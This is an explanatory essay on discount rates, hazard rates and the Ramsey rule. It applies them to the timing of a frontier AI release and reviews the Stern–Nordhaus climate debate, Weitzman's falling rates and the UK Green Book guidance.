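# Discount rates and hazard rates in weighing near-term AI benefits against catastrophe

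## Discount rates, hazard rates and the value of waiting

A developer that has finished a frontier AI model (one of the most capable systems of its day) can release it now or spend a year making it safer first. Waiting delays any benefits from the model but may lower the chance that its release ends in catastrophe. Weighing these effects requires a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a benefit counts for less when it comes later, and a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. The event that matters most here is human extinction, though for some purposes it is the death of an individual.

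Economists argue over whether to discount at 1% a year or 5%, and a year of safety work might lower the chance of catastrophe from, say, 5% to 4%. Because these quantities are similar in size, a seemingly technical dispute about discounting can determine whether a model comes out this year or next.

### The discount factor

In *Discounting for Public Policy*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2017) defines the discount factor for year t as the most consumption a society should be willing to give up today to gain one unit of consumption t years from now. The discount rate is the proportional rate at which that factor falls over time. If the discount rate is constant at r, the factor is e^(−rt).

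At a discount rate of 3% a year, a unit of consumption is worth 0.97 of a unit today if it comes in a year, 0.05 if it comes in a century and 0.0025 if it comes in two centuries. At 1%, the figures are 0.99, 0.37 and 0.14. Postponing a benefit by one year only slightly reduces its value at either rate, but the choice of rate greatly changes how much the far future counts. Greaves traces the dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over spending on climate change almost entirely to their discount rates, 1.4% for Stern and 5% for Nordhaus.

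The usual argument for a constant rate comes from Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). If people in 1928 applied a higher rate to the next fifty years than to later ones, they would compare the year 2000 with 2050 at the low rate. People alive in 2000 would make the same comparison at the high rate, so the two generations would disagree even though neither had learnt anything new. Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, give a short proof along these lines. If the discount factor f depends only on the length of the wait, and discounting over t years and then x more gives the same answer as discounting over t + x years at once, then f(t + x) = f(t) × f(x). Among continuous functions that shrink towards zero, only exponentials satisfy this.

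Brody and Hughston object to what this implies over very long periods, because a society could then fund a project that pays off in 200 years but refuse one with the same payoff in 300. Their objection hardly matters for a delay of a year or two, but it matters more for the centuries that a catastrophe would wipe out.

### Time preference, growth and survival

Pure time preference, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. Ramsey thought it had no place in a nation's decisions because discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". His paper still includes a positive ρ in some of its calculations, with an illustrative rate of about ¾% a year, at which welfare a century away counts for roughly half. Ramsey had expressed a preference for the present in an earlier after-dinner talk.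 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorse the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that the two are consistent because the talk concerned Ramsey's personal rate and the paper concerned the public one. A developer choosing a release date is choosing for other people, so the public rate applies, however impatient the developer may be.

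Greaves collects the arguments on both sides. One argument against a positive ρ is impartiality, since curing a headache seems to be worth the same in any year. Another is the case of Sarah, who could live in this century or the next and would be slightly better off in the next, without affecting anyone else's welfare. A positive ρ can rank the later life as the worse outcome even though it is better for Sarah. In favour of a positive ρ, Kenneth Arrow calculated that under plausible-looking assumptions a zero rate would oblige people to save over two thirds of their income for their successors. That is a serious objection for saving, where a poorer generation pays for a richer one. It applies less well to extinction, where the loss is whole lives rather than extra income for the well-off.

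Growth is a reason to discount that has nothing to do with impatience. If people in 2060 are richer than people today, an extra pound will do less for them. Let g be the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and let η measure how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Suppose marginal utility, the welfare gained from one more unit of consumption, equals c^(−η) at consumption level c. Consumption grows by a factor e^(gt) over t years, so marginal utility shrinks by a factor e^(−ηgt). Pure time preference shrinks the weight on that utility by a further e^(−ρt). A unit of consumption in year t is therefore worth e^(−(ρ + ηg)t) units today, which means that the consumption discount rate is

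r = ρ + ηg

Economists call r = ρ + ηg the Ramsey rule. Ramsey did not print it in this form, but it follows directly from an equation in his 1928 paper. Under that equation, marginal utility falls at the rate r − ρ when a nation saves the right amount. Marginal utility falls at the rate ηg when consumption grows at g, so r − ρ = ηg. If ρ is 1%, η is 1 and g is 2%, then r is 3%, and two thirds of it comes from growth.

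Setting η = 1 gives logarithmic utility, under which doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of an extra pound. On this view, it is worth taking a pound from someone with £50,000 if at least 40p reaches someone with £20,000. In *Discounting for climate change*, an earlier version of the same survey, Greaves distinguishes three things that η determines in the standard model: aversion to inequality between generations, aversion to inequality among people alive at the same time, and aversion to risk. Anyone who chooses η to get a sensible discount rate therefore also chooses an attitude to risk, including the risk of releasing a dangerous model.

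Survival is the remaining reason. A benefit due in fifty years is worth nothing if no one is there to receive it. Suppose humanity faces a constant yearly hazard of extinction h. In every short interval the probability of survival shrinks by the same proportion, so the chance that humanity is still there after t years is e^(−ht). Expected welfare in year t is the welfare that survivors would enjoy multiplied by that chance. With time preference included, the weight on it is

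e^(−ρt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(ρ + h)t)

Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of catastrophe over the coming century, for example, works out at a constant hazard of about 0.18% a year. (Ord includes AI among the causes. When h stands for the background hazard, the risk from the release itself has to come out, or it counts twice.)

The formula adds h to ρ, but they are different kinds of thing. Evidence about asteroids or pathogens can show that someone has h wrong, while no observation could show that someone has ρ wrong. A release may also change h, but not ρ. Brody and Hughston compare the risk of calamity to credit risk, since a lender who charges an unreliable borrower more is not being impatient. They would move this risk from the discount rate to the description of the payoff. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, does this in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin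 Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), multiplying each year's discounted utility by a term that equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. The two rates are easy to confuse. Stern's 0.1% a year often appears in tables as time preference, and Greaves adds a note that it is an allowance for existential risk.

### Whose survival

The hazard to use in the formula depends on whose welfare counts. On the impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people matters as well as that of people alive now. Because new people are born as others die, the stream of welfare continues until extinction, so the relevant hazard is that of extinction, h. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, matter. Each of them will die, probably within decades, so the relevant hazard is the individual's hazard of death, m. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*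 (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, derive the same split from a model without pure time preference. A purely selfish individual discounts at m + h. A family line in which births exactly replace deaths discounts at h alone, because births offset the deaths of individuals but not extinction.

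A remaining life expectancy of 40 years, which Bostrom takes as the present average, corresponds to a constant m of 2.5% a year, more than ten times the hazard implied by Ord's figure. Moving between the two views can therefore matter more than most disputes about ρ. In the Australian Treasury address, Leigh follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in explaining that, on a strict person-affecting view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills but does not harm those who are never born. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value. Many people share that intuition, but it does not settle how much weight such lives should get against people who are dying now.

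Because h acts like impatience, Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is likelier will discount the future more and so have less reason to pay for preventing it. That depends on whether prevention removes a fixed amount of the hazard or a fixed proportion of it. A future with constant welfare w a year is worth w/(ρ + h), so removing a fixed amount is worth less when h is high. Removing a fixed proportion, such as a tenth, is worth more as h rises, until h equals ρ. With ρ at 1% and h well below that, a higher estimate of the hazard is a reason to spend more on measures that remove a fixed proportion of it.

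### Welfare, money and lives

The ηg term in the Ramsey rule adjusts for the fact that a richer person gets less welfare from an extra pound, so it applies only to consumption. If an analyst has already converted pounds into welfare, discounting the result at r makes this adjustment twice. Years of healthy life do not need the adjustment at all, because someone whose life a new drug saves in 2060 does not value it less for living in a richer country.

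Leigh says the usual discount rate of 3 to 5% makes sense for comparing streams of income but is poorly suited to valuing the survival of future generations. At 5%, according to the Australian Treasury address, Christopher Columbus is worth more than all 8 billion people now alive. The opposite mistake is to discount money at ρ. The revenue a developer loses by releasing late is money, so r is the right sort of rate for it.

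Even for consumption, the rule applies only to small changes that leave the path of growth unaffected. Greaves treats this as a difficulty in applying the framework to climate change, and it matters here because neither extinction nor a technology that multiplies human welfare is a small change. It is safer to convert everything into welfare first and then discount at ρ, with the hazards entered separately.

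### The hurdle for delay

Let welfare be 1 a year before release and q a year after a successful release. The background extinction hazard is h₀ before release and h₁ after a successful one. A release at a given date causes a catastrophe with probability P, and a catastrophe leaves no welfare. The prize, meaning the value of the future once a release has succeeded, is q/(ρ + h₁), because welfare is q every year and its weight shrinks at the rate ρ + h₁.

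Now compare releasing today with waiting another year. People live through the extra year at the old level of welfare, which is worth 1. If P falls during the year, the fall is worth that many percentage points of the prize. Against this, the expected prize, (1 − P) × q/(ρ + h₁), loses a proportion ρ + h₀ of its value by coming a year later. Waiting pays if the gains exceed the loss:

1 + (fall in P) × q/(ρ + h₁) > (ρ + h₀)(1 − P) × q/(ρ + h₁)

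Dividing through by the prize gives

fall in P > (ρ + h₀)(1 − P) − (ρ + h₁)/q

The right-hand side is the hurdle for delay. Bostrom derives the same condition, with individual mortality in place of extinction, by differentiating the full value of release with respect to its date and rearranging the resulting threshold for P. Strictly, the condition applies to each instant of waiting. For a whole year, the exact hurdle is slightly higher, by about 0.5% in relative terms when ρ + h₀ is near 1%.

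The term (ρ + h₀)(1 − P) includes ρ because a later prize counts for less, h₀ because humanity may not last until the release, and 1 − P because a release that would have failed anyway has no prize to postpone. The subtracted term, (ρ + h₁)/q, is the value of the year of ordinary life that people get while they wait, as a fraction of the prize. It is large when life after release is not much better than life before, and tiny when the prize is enormous.

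Some invented numbers help. Take ρ = 1%, h₀ = 0.1%, h₁ = 0.05%, P = 5% and q = 10. The prize is worth about 952 years of present welfare. Postponing it costs 1.1% × 0.95, or 1.045%, and the year lived while waiting gives back 1/952, or 0.105%. The hurdle is 0.94 percentage points, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it brings P down from 5% to about 4.06% or less. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following:

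| Change from the example | Hurdle (percentage points a year) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.94 |
| Welfare only doubles (q = 2) | 0.52 |
| Welfare rises a thousandfold (q = 1,000) | 1.04 |
| Release is a coin flip (P = 50%) | 0.45 |
| No pure time preference (ρ = 0) | 0.09 |
| Welfare discounted, wrongly, at r = 3% | 2.64 |
| Individual mortality (2.5% before, 0.07% after) in place of extinction | 3.2 |

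When q is very large and P is small, the hurdle is close to ρ + h₀, here 1.1 points. Past a certain point, a better technology barely raises the hurdle, and going from ten times present welfare to a thousand times adds only a tenth of a point. By contrast, dropping pure time preference removes nine tenths of the hurdle, and using the consumption rate by mistake nearly triples it.

To get from the hurdle to a release date one also needs k, the proportional yearly rate at which P falls during the delay. The fall in P is then about kP a year, and waiting pays for as long as P is above

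[(ρ + h₀) − (ρ + h₁)/q] / (ρ + h₀ + k)

With k at 30% and the other numbers as before, that threshold is 3.2%, and the best release date is about eighteen months away. Even if q is unlimited, the threshold rises only to 3.5% and the best date comes about four months earlier. Bostrom likewise notes that even for an infinite prize, it is worth waiting while the risk is high enough and still falling.

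If k is constant, each further year of work removes fewer percentage points as P falls, and the hurdle slowly rises, so once waiting stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again. But if safety research stalls for a year and then has a breakthrough, a developer that checks only the next year's progress will release too early. The condition also assumes that the developer controls the release date, and a rival with a similar model can take that control away.

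### Why discounting pulls both ways

People who care less about the future may or may not be keener to release. They dislike having the prize postponed. But they also put less value on the long future that a catastrophe would destroy, so a given fall in P is worth less welfare to them, and the ordinary year they live through while waiting matters more by comparison.

Which effect is stronger depends on q and P. Raising ρ by one percentage point changes the hurdle by (1 − P) − 1/q points, which is positive when q(1 − P) is greater than 1. Heavier discounting therefore favours earlier release if expected welfare just after the release, counting the chance of catastrophe, is higher than welfare now. An improvement of more than about 5% is enough when P = 5%, but welfare has to more than double when P = 50%. If it exactly doubles in the second case, ρ has no effect on the hurdle.

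Bostrom finds the same reversal in the person-affecting model. If a successful release makes lives longer but no better, a higher ρ always strengthens the case for delay. If it also makes them much better, a higher ρ strengthens the case for haste. Bostrom compares this to a heart patient considering a risky operation. If the operation would only add decades to the end of life, an impatient patient gives those decades little weight and puts it off. If it would also end daily pain, the same impatience is a reason to have it sooner.

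## Stern against Nordhaus on climate change

In 2006 the British government published the Stern Review, which it had commissioned from Nicholas Stern. Stern concluded that the world should cut greenhouse gas emissions sharply and immediately, at a cost of about 1% of GDP a year, because unchecked warming would cost far more. William Nordhaus, who had been modelling the economics of climate change for three decades, thought carbon controls should start gently and tighten over time.

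In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) argued that Stern's conclusion depended on a near-zero rate of time preference combined with a particular utility function. He wrote that the case for extreme immediate action would not hold with values closer to actual interest and saving rates.

### Two discount rates

Stern set pure time preference (ρ) at 0.1% a year and the curvature of utility (η) at 1, and expected consumption per person to grow (g) at about 1.3% a year. The Ramsey rule, r = ρ + ηg, then gives a consumption discount rate (r) of 1.4%. Nordhaus used a ρ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and a g of about 2%, which gives 5.5%.

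At Stern's rate, $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $25 today. At Nordhaus's rate, it is worth 41 cents, or 67 cents using Greaves's rounder figure of 5%. Two economists who agreed completely about the damage could therefore differ about sixtyfold on how much to pay to prevent it.

The economist Martin Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, reduces the dispute to one sum. Suppose the world gives up 1% of GDP now to prevent damage worth 5% of GDP in a hundred years. GDP grows by a factor of e^(100g) in the meantime, and discounting shrinks the benefit by e^(−100r), so each dollar spent returns

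5 × e^(−100(r − g)), where r − g = ρ + (η − 1)g

When η is 1, growth cancels out, leaving only ρ. The table gives the formula's results for Stern's values, Nordhaus's values, and combinations of the two.

| Values | ρ | η | g | r | $100 in a century, valued today | Benefit per $1 spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $25 | $4.50 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's ρ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $6.10 | $1.10 |
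| Stern, with Nordhaus's η | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | $6.70 | $1.20 |
| Stern, with both | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $1.70 | $0.30 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $0.41 | $0.15 |
| Weitzman's guess at what most economists would choose | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $0.25 | $0.09 |

Changing either ρ or η alone leaves the spending barely worthwhile, but changing both means it no longer is. This fits Nordhaus's complaint about the combination. However, the calculation also assumes damage of 5% of GDP, and Weitzman puts the usual estimates at 0 to 3%. At 3%, changing either ρ or η would be enough to make the spending not worthwhile.

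Full climate models show the same sensitivity. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, reports figures that Nordhaus supplied from DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. These runs used an older calibration in which η was 1, as in Stern's work, and ρ started at 3% a year and fell to about 1% over three centuries. DICE put the damage from an extra ton of carbon at about $13. With Stern's ρ, it gave about $150. Stern's own figure, from a different model called PAGE, was about $310. So the change in ρ multiplied the carbon price by almost twelve, and all the other differences between the two models, including their climate science, only doubled it. (A somewhat more alarming worst case in DICE, combined with Stern's ρ, took the price to $400.)

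The argument began before 2006. William Cline called for aggressive action in 1992 using a discount rate of 1.5%, and Weitzman points out that Cline and Nordhaus had much the same dispute. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, still cites Stern as the most prominent example of a discount rate determining the result of a climate model.

### Stern's ρ is an extinction hazard

*Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (Dietz, Hope and colleagues, 2007), which Stern co-wrote in reply to critics, confirms that the 0.1% is an allowance for extinction. Stern's pure time preference is therefore zero, and the background extinction hazard h is 0.1% a year, which implies a 9.5% chance of extinction over a century (1 − e^(−0.1)).

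Dietz and colleagues accept that this may sound pessimistic, and say that people who think so should discount less. They also mention the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity even odds of surviving the century, which implies an extinction risk of about 0.7% a year. Using that rate in Stern's calculation raises r to 2% and cuts the value of the $100 from $25 to about $13.50. A higher estimate of extinction risk therefore weakens the case for climate policy, unless climate change causes the extinction.

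Nordhaus chose his ρ of 1.5%, together with η, so that the model would match the returns people earn on their investments. Stern's ρ is instead an estimate of extinction risk. Nordhaus's value cannot be one, since an annual hazard of 1.5% would imply a 78% chance of extinction within a century.

### Ethics or markets

The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate change, distinguishes a prescriptive approach to discounting, based on the rate society ought to use, from a descriptive approach, based on the rates savers and investors actually use. Stern took the prescriptive approach and Nordhaus the descriptive one.

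Dietz and colleagues argue that pure time preference amounts to "discrimination by date of birth". At 2% a year, someone born in 2008 counts for half as much as someone born in 1973. At 3%, people alive at the end of this century count for about a tenth as much as people today, however rich or poor they are. Even if people prefer to enjoy things sooner themselves, it is hard to see why that entitles them to discount other people's lives. There is also no market in which one generation decides together what to leave to the next.

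Weitzman thinks this replaces the public's values with the economist's. Economists are supposed to distinguish their own taste for apples over oranges from other people's, and he would have liked at least an attempt to infer society's ρ from what people do.

Another argument, from opportunity cost, does not depend on impatience. A dollar invested at 5.5% grows to $245 in a century. If the same dollar spent on cutting emissions prevents only $100 of damage, people in the next century would be better off with the investment. Dasgupta attributes a version of this argument to Nordhaus and others, who would build up physical capital and skills first and divert money to the climate later. Dietz and colleagues reply that nobody knows what investments will earn over such a long period, that climate damage may itself lower the return, and that some of the harm will be irreversible by the time the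 money is available. The argument also holds only if someone sets up a fund and several generations leave it alone.

A deeper problem with the descriptive approach is that markets do not offer a single rate. By Weitzman's figures, short-term American government debt has returned about 1% a year after inflation and shares about 7%. He calculates that the standard model would need a ρ of about 151% a year and an η of about 150 to explain both returns. Nobody believes those values, so we cannot simply infer either parameter from market behaviour.

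Which return to use depends on whether the benefits of cutting emissions rise and fall with the economy. If they do, the return on shares is the right comparison. But much of the damage would fall on farmland, coasts and wildlife, and may have little to do with progress in industries such as computing or furniture-making. Weitzman calculates that if the benefits are half correlated with the economy, the rate over a century is 1.7%, because the low rate dominates over long periods. That is close to Stern's figure, though it comes from market data. Weitzman does not insist on this correlation, but the calculation shows that a descriptive approach need not lead to Nordhaus's rate.

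### The wrinkle

Nordhaus's best-known objection is a thought experiment in which scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that will reduce consumption by 0.1% from 2200 onwards, forever. Under Stern's assumptions, it would be worth giving up to 56% of one year's world consumption, roughly $30 trillion, to remove it. Average consumption would fall from $10,000 to $4,400 for a year so that people two centuries later could consume $130,000 each instead of $129,870.

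The 56% is easy to check. With logarithmic utility, losing 0.1% of consumption costs about 0.001 units of welfare at any income. Adding up those losses from year 200 onwards, discounted at 0.1% a year, gives

0.001 × e^(−0.2) / 0.001 = 0.82

A single year's sacrifice of 0.82 units leaves people with e^(−0.82), or 44%, of their consumption. Half of the total comes from losses after about 2890.

The justified payment depends on η as well as on pure time preference. Raising ρ to 1.5% while keeping Stern's other values cuts the payment to about 0.3% of a year's consumption, and raising η to 2 while keeping Stern's ρ cuts it almost as far, to 0.4%. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that with Stern's values the sum of all future welfare only just converges, which puts a lot of weight on distant damage, and that some people will find this inappropriate.

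The example is persuasive partly because the people who gain are thirteen times richer than the people who pay. If the wrinkle instead killed one person in a thousand every year from 2200, a very large payment would seem much less absurd.

### Dasgupta on saving

Dasgupta largely accepts a ρ of 0.1% but objects to setting η at 1. In Dasgupta's view, combining that η with such a low ρ implies that people today should make huge sacrifices for successors who will probably be much better off.

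To show how huge, Dasgupta imagines an economy without uncertainty in which investment always earns 4% a year. Weitzman gives the formula behind this kind of calculation. If people save a share s of their income and earn a return r on it, consumption grows at g = sr. Substituting that into the Ramsey rule and rearranging gives

s = (r − ρ) / (ηr)

With r at 4%, ρ at 0.1% and η at 1, the optimal saving rate is 97.5%. The United Kingdom was saving about 15% of GDP at the time. Dasgupta calls the result "patently absurd" and concludes that an η of 1 cannot be right.

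Dietz and colleagues answer that the calculation leaves out technical progress. If technology makes people richer anyway, they need to save much less to reach the best growth path. In the textbook growth model, technology drives long-run growth and the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. If the population is constant and capital does not wear out, the optimal long-run saving rate in this model is capital's share of national income multiplied by g/r. With a capital share of 30%, Stern's values give a saving rate of 28% and Nordhaus's give 11%.

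So the 97.5% is shocking mostly because of the assumption that investment keeps earning 4% however much people save. In the formula without technical progress, even Weitzman's preferred values imply a saving rate of 33%. The remaining objection is that Stern's values call for roughly twice the saving that Dasgupta observed, which is awkward for Stern but hardly shows that his values are absurd.

Dietz and colleagues point out that if η is 2 and one person has five times the resources of another, an extra pound is worth 25 times as much to the poorer person. Taking a pound from the richer person would be justified even if 95% of it were lost in the transfer. Anyone who uses an η of 2 for climate policy should therefore favour strong redistribution today. Weitzman accuses Stern of the opposite inconsistency, because Stern stresses the harm to the world's poor, which suggests a high η, but uses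 a low η to compare the present with a richer future.

Dasgupta also points out that a higher η does not always mean giving less weight to the future. If warming made consumption fall by 1% a year, an η of 2 and a ρ of 0.1% would give a discount rate of −1.9%, and $100 of damage in a century would be worth about $670 today. Whether a higher η supports more or less action depends on how likely such futures are.

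### Weitzman on disasters

Weitzman agrees with the critics that Stern's discount rate is too low, but thinks both camps focus on the wrong problem. They treat climate policy mainly as a way to shift consumption between a poorer present and a richer future, while he would treat it as insurance against ruin. From the IPCC's 2007 projections, he calculates about a 3% chance of more than 6°C of further warming within a century, and a higher chance after that.

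Possibilities like these can dominate the sum because an extra unit of consumption is worth most to people who have almost nothing. If consumption grows by g, the value of an extra unit changes by a factor of e^(−ηg), which is enormous when g is very negative. If growth follows a bell curve whose spread is known, very negative growth is rare enough for the average value to stay finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited experience. Allowing for this uncertainty turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, whose tails thin out too slowly to offset the rise in e^(−ηg), so the average becomes infinite for any positive η.

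An infinite value is no guide to how much a government should spend, since it would justify any sum. The infinity arises because this type of utility function sets no limit on how bad destitution can be, and it disappears if survival is given a finite value. The more modest claim, that unlikely disasters may matter more than the central forecast, holds without it. Dietz and colleagues found evidence for this claim using the PAGE model. When they replaced the model's range of possibilities with a single best guess for each input, the estimated cost of climate change dropped by about as much as it did under very different discounting assumptions.

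Weitzman concludes that Stern may turn out to be right for the wrong reasons, but does not endorse Stern's programme. Instead, Weitzman recommends tightening emissions limits steadily while paying for research into early warnings and emergency measures, then reconsidering all-out action in ten or twenty years. Weitzman accepts that the case for cutting emissions drastically now is much stronger if the warnings come too late or nothing can be done by then.

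### Discounting lives

Andrew Leigh's example about Columbus, from the 2026 Australian Treasury address, also applies to the future. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one life in Leigh's audience is worth more than 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. The arithmetic is right, since e^(0.05 × 500) is about 72 billion, and the claim holds at any rate above about 4.6%.

The example does not refute Nordhaus, because his 5.5% rate applies to consumption. People will pay more to avoid a given risk of death as they get richer, and a model that raises the money value of a life accordingly can cancel the ηg part of the rate, but ρ remains. At Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5%, one life today is worth about 1,800 lives in five hundred years, compared with 1.6 at Stern's 0.1%. Many people who would happily discount the income of their rich descendants at 5% would balk at applying Nordhaus's ratio to lives.

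### What experts recommend

*Discounting Disentangled* (2018), by Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman and colleagues, surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting. The median recommendation for long-term public projects, excluding any risk premium, was 2% a year, and more than three quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. The median ρ was 0.5%, and the most common answer was zero. At 2%, the $100 of damage is worth $13.50 today, which is much closer to Stern's valuation than to Nordhaus's. Most respondents did not get their rate from the simple Ramsey rule, so experts who agree on 2% often disagree about why.

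Frikk Nesje and colleagues later put similar questions to philosophers and reported the main result in the title of their paper, *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons* (2023). Neither survey can show that a ρ of 0.5% is correct, but together they make it hard to present either Nordhaus's rate or a strict zero as the settled view among experts.

### From climate to AI

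The disagreement about ρ applies to AI almost unchanged. In the earlier example of a release with a 5% chance of catastrophe, delay is justified if it lowers that chance by at least 0.09 percentage points a year under Stern's assumptions, or about 1.4 points a year with Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5%. A safety programme that lowers it by half a point a year would therefore justify delay for Stern but not for Nordhaus. With the experts' median ρ of 0.5%, the threshold is about half a point, so the same programme is a close call.

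The rest of the climate calculation applies less well to AI. About three quarters of Nordhaus's 5.5% is the growth term, ηg, which drops out when the stakes are measured in welfare. Growth is also harder to treat as given, because AI may raise it. The argument from opportunity cost relies on a fund being able to compensate people for damage such as a flooded coast, which is impossible after an extinction because nobody is left to pay.

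Climate policy gives up consumption now for a gain that may be centuries away, so a higher discount rate nearly always weakens the case for it. Delaying an AI system, by contrast, gives up gains that could start next year to avoid a loss that could also come next year. Waiting one year reduces the value of a benefit by 1.4% at Stern's rate and 5.4% at Nordhaus's, a fourfold difference instead of a sixtyfold one.

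Weitzman's case for waiting to learn more supports delaying emissions cuts in the climate debate, but with AI it supports delaying a system's release. Waiting on climate means continuing to emit, so the danger grows during the research. With an AI system, the irreversible step is the release, and a developer can study the system before releasing it.

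## Discount rates that fall over time in British and American rules

Stern and Nordhaus each chose one constant rate. In 1998 Martin Weitzman showed that a government unsure which constant rate is right will get the wrong answer over long periods if it averages the possible rates.

### Averaging the factors

Suppose the right discount rate is constant, with equal chances of being 1% or 7%, and a project will pay £1 million in 100 years. That payment is worth about £368,000 today at 1% and about £900 at 7%, an average of about £184,000. Discounting at the average rate of 4% gives only about £18,000.

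The £184,000 is the right figure because it is the expected present value of the payment. It comes from averaging the discount factors, and a single rate of 1.69% would give the same result. The 7% possibility contributes less to the average as the wait gets longer.

| Years | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | Equivalent constant rate | Rate for the next year alone | Factor at 4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
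| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.56% | 3.1% | 0.670 |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.0009 | 0.184 | 1.69% | 1.0% | 0.018 |
| 300 | 0.050 | under 0.000000001 | 0.025 | 1.23% | 1.0% | 0.000006 |

Brody and Hughston give a short proof that, for any finite list of candidate rates, the equivalent rate tends towards the lowest as the horizon lengthens, even if the lowest is unlikely. If the 1% rate had only one chance in a hundred, the equivalent rate over 300 years would still be about 2.5%.

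The equivalent rate falls over time only if the uncertainty persists. If each year's rate were drawn independently, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the equivalent rate would stay just under 4% however long the wait.

### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that the same reasoning seems to give the opposite answer when one compounds today's cost forward instead of discounting the future benefit back. A pound invested for 100 years grows to £2.72 at 1% or £1,097 at 7%, an average of £550. A project would then have to return £550 in a century for every pound spent, compared with only £5.42 under Weitzman's method. The £550 is equivalent to an effective rate of 6.3%, and over longer periods the effective rate rises towards the highest candidate rate.

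Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010, and Mark Freeman published a resolution the same year. The simple averages ignore how rich people are when the money arrives. The £1,097 arrives only if investments have earned 7% for a century, in which case everyone is already very rich.

This is easy to check with logarithmic utility (η = 1). If people save optimally, their consumption grows at r − ρ, so after a century they consume about 403 times as much in the 7% case as in the 1% case. An extra £1,097 is then worth the same to them as £2.72 is to people in the 1% case. Measured in pounds from the 1% case, investing £1 therefore yields £2.72 in both cases. A guaranteed pound from the project is worth £1 in the 1% case and a 403rd of that in the 7% case, which averages about 50p. To match the investment, the project has to pay 2.72/0.501, or £5.42, as Weitzman said. With other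 values of η, the two methods still agree and the rate still falls towards the lowest candidate, but at a different speed.

### The Green Book

The Green Book is the UK Treasury's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of public projects and regulations. It has used falling rates since 2003. In February 2026, HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) still built the starting rate as follows:

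0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

The 0.5% is pure time preference (ρ), and the bracket is ηg. The 1.0% is an allowance for catastrophe, which the Treasury calls L. (Confusingly, the Treasury uses ρ for the first two terms together.)

At 1% a year, L is ten times Stern's allowance for extinction. If it were purely an extinction hazard, it would imply a 63% chance that humanity dies out within a century. But the Treasury also uses L to cover disruption from events such as natural disasters, and it includes a small premium because public projects tend to pay off most when the economy is doing well. The 1% is therefore unsuitable as the background hazard h in a model of AI risk.

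The 3.5% rate applies for the first 30 years, followed by 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. Each rate applies only to the years in its band, so a benefit in year 40 is discounted at 3.5% for thirty years and 3.0% for ten. On this schedule, £100 due in a century is worth £5.08 today, compared with £3.21 at a constant 3.5%. For projects that last more than 50 years, analysts repeat the calculation with pure time preference set to zero, which raises the £5.08 to £7.74. The Treasury cites Stern's ethical argument as the reason for this test.

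The Treasury's discount rate for effects on health and life starts at 1.5%, because it leaves out the growth term ηg. A year of healthy life 30 years from now therefore counts as 0.64 of a year today, while a pound counts as 36p.

In December 2025 the Treasury commissioned Freeman and the economist Ben Groom to review the Green Book's discount rates. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) recommended lowering the starting rate to 3%. The University of York (2026) reported that the Chancellor, John Healey, had confirmed the cut in the Budget, and that ministers had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The update log for HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) records a change to the discounting approach on 28 October 2026. The 3% starting rate and a review every five years are now policy. The other figures below are the review's recommendations, not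 all of which the Treasury accepted in full.

A half-point change in the discount rate can change the headline cost of an agreement without changing the payments. In September 2026 an opposition MP asked how the new rate affected the cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. The Foreign Office replied, in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money and only their calculated present value had changed. If the payments are treated as a level stream, their present value is about £2.9 billion on the February schedule and about £3.2 billion if only the first band is cut to 3%.

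Freeman and Groom calculated their 3% rate differently from the old formula. They kept ρ at 0.5%, raised η to 1.25 and lowered g to 1.5%, because the Treasury's 2% was the average for 1949 to 1999. They then subtracted 0.5 percentage points for rare economic disasters. This gave 1.875%, which they rounded up to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, other countries' rules and a survey. Finally, they added a premium of one percentage point for the risk that a project pays off least when people most need the money.

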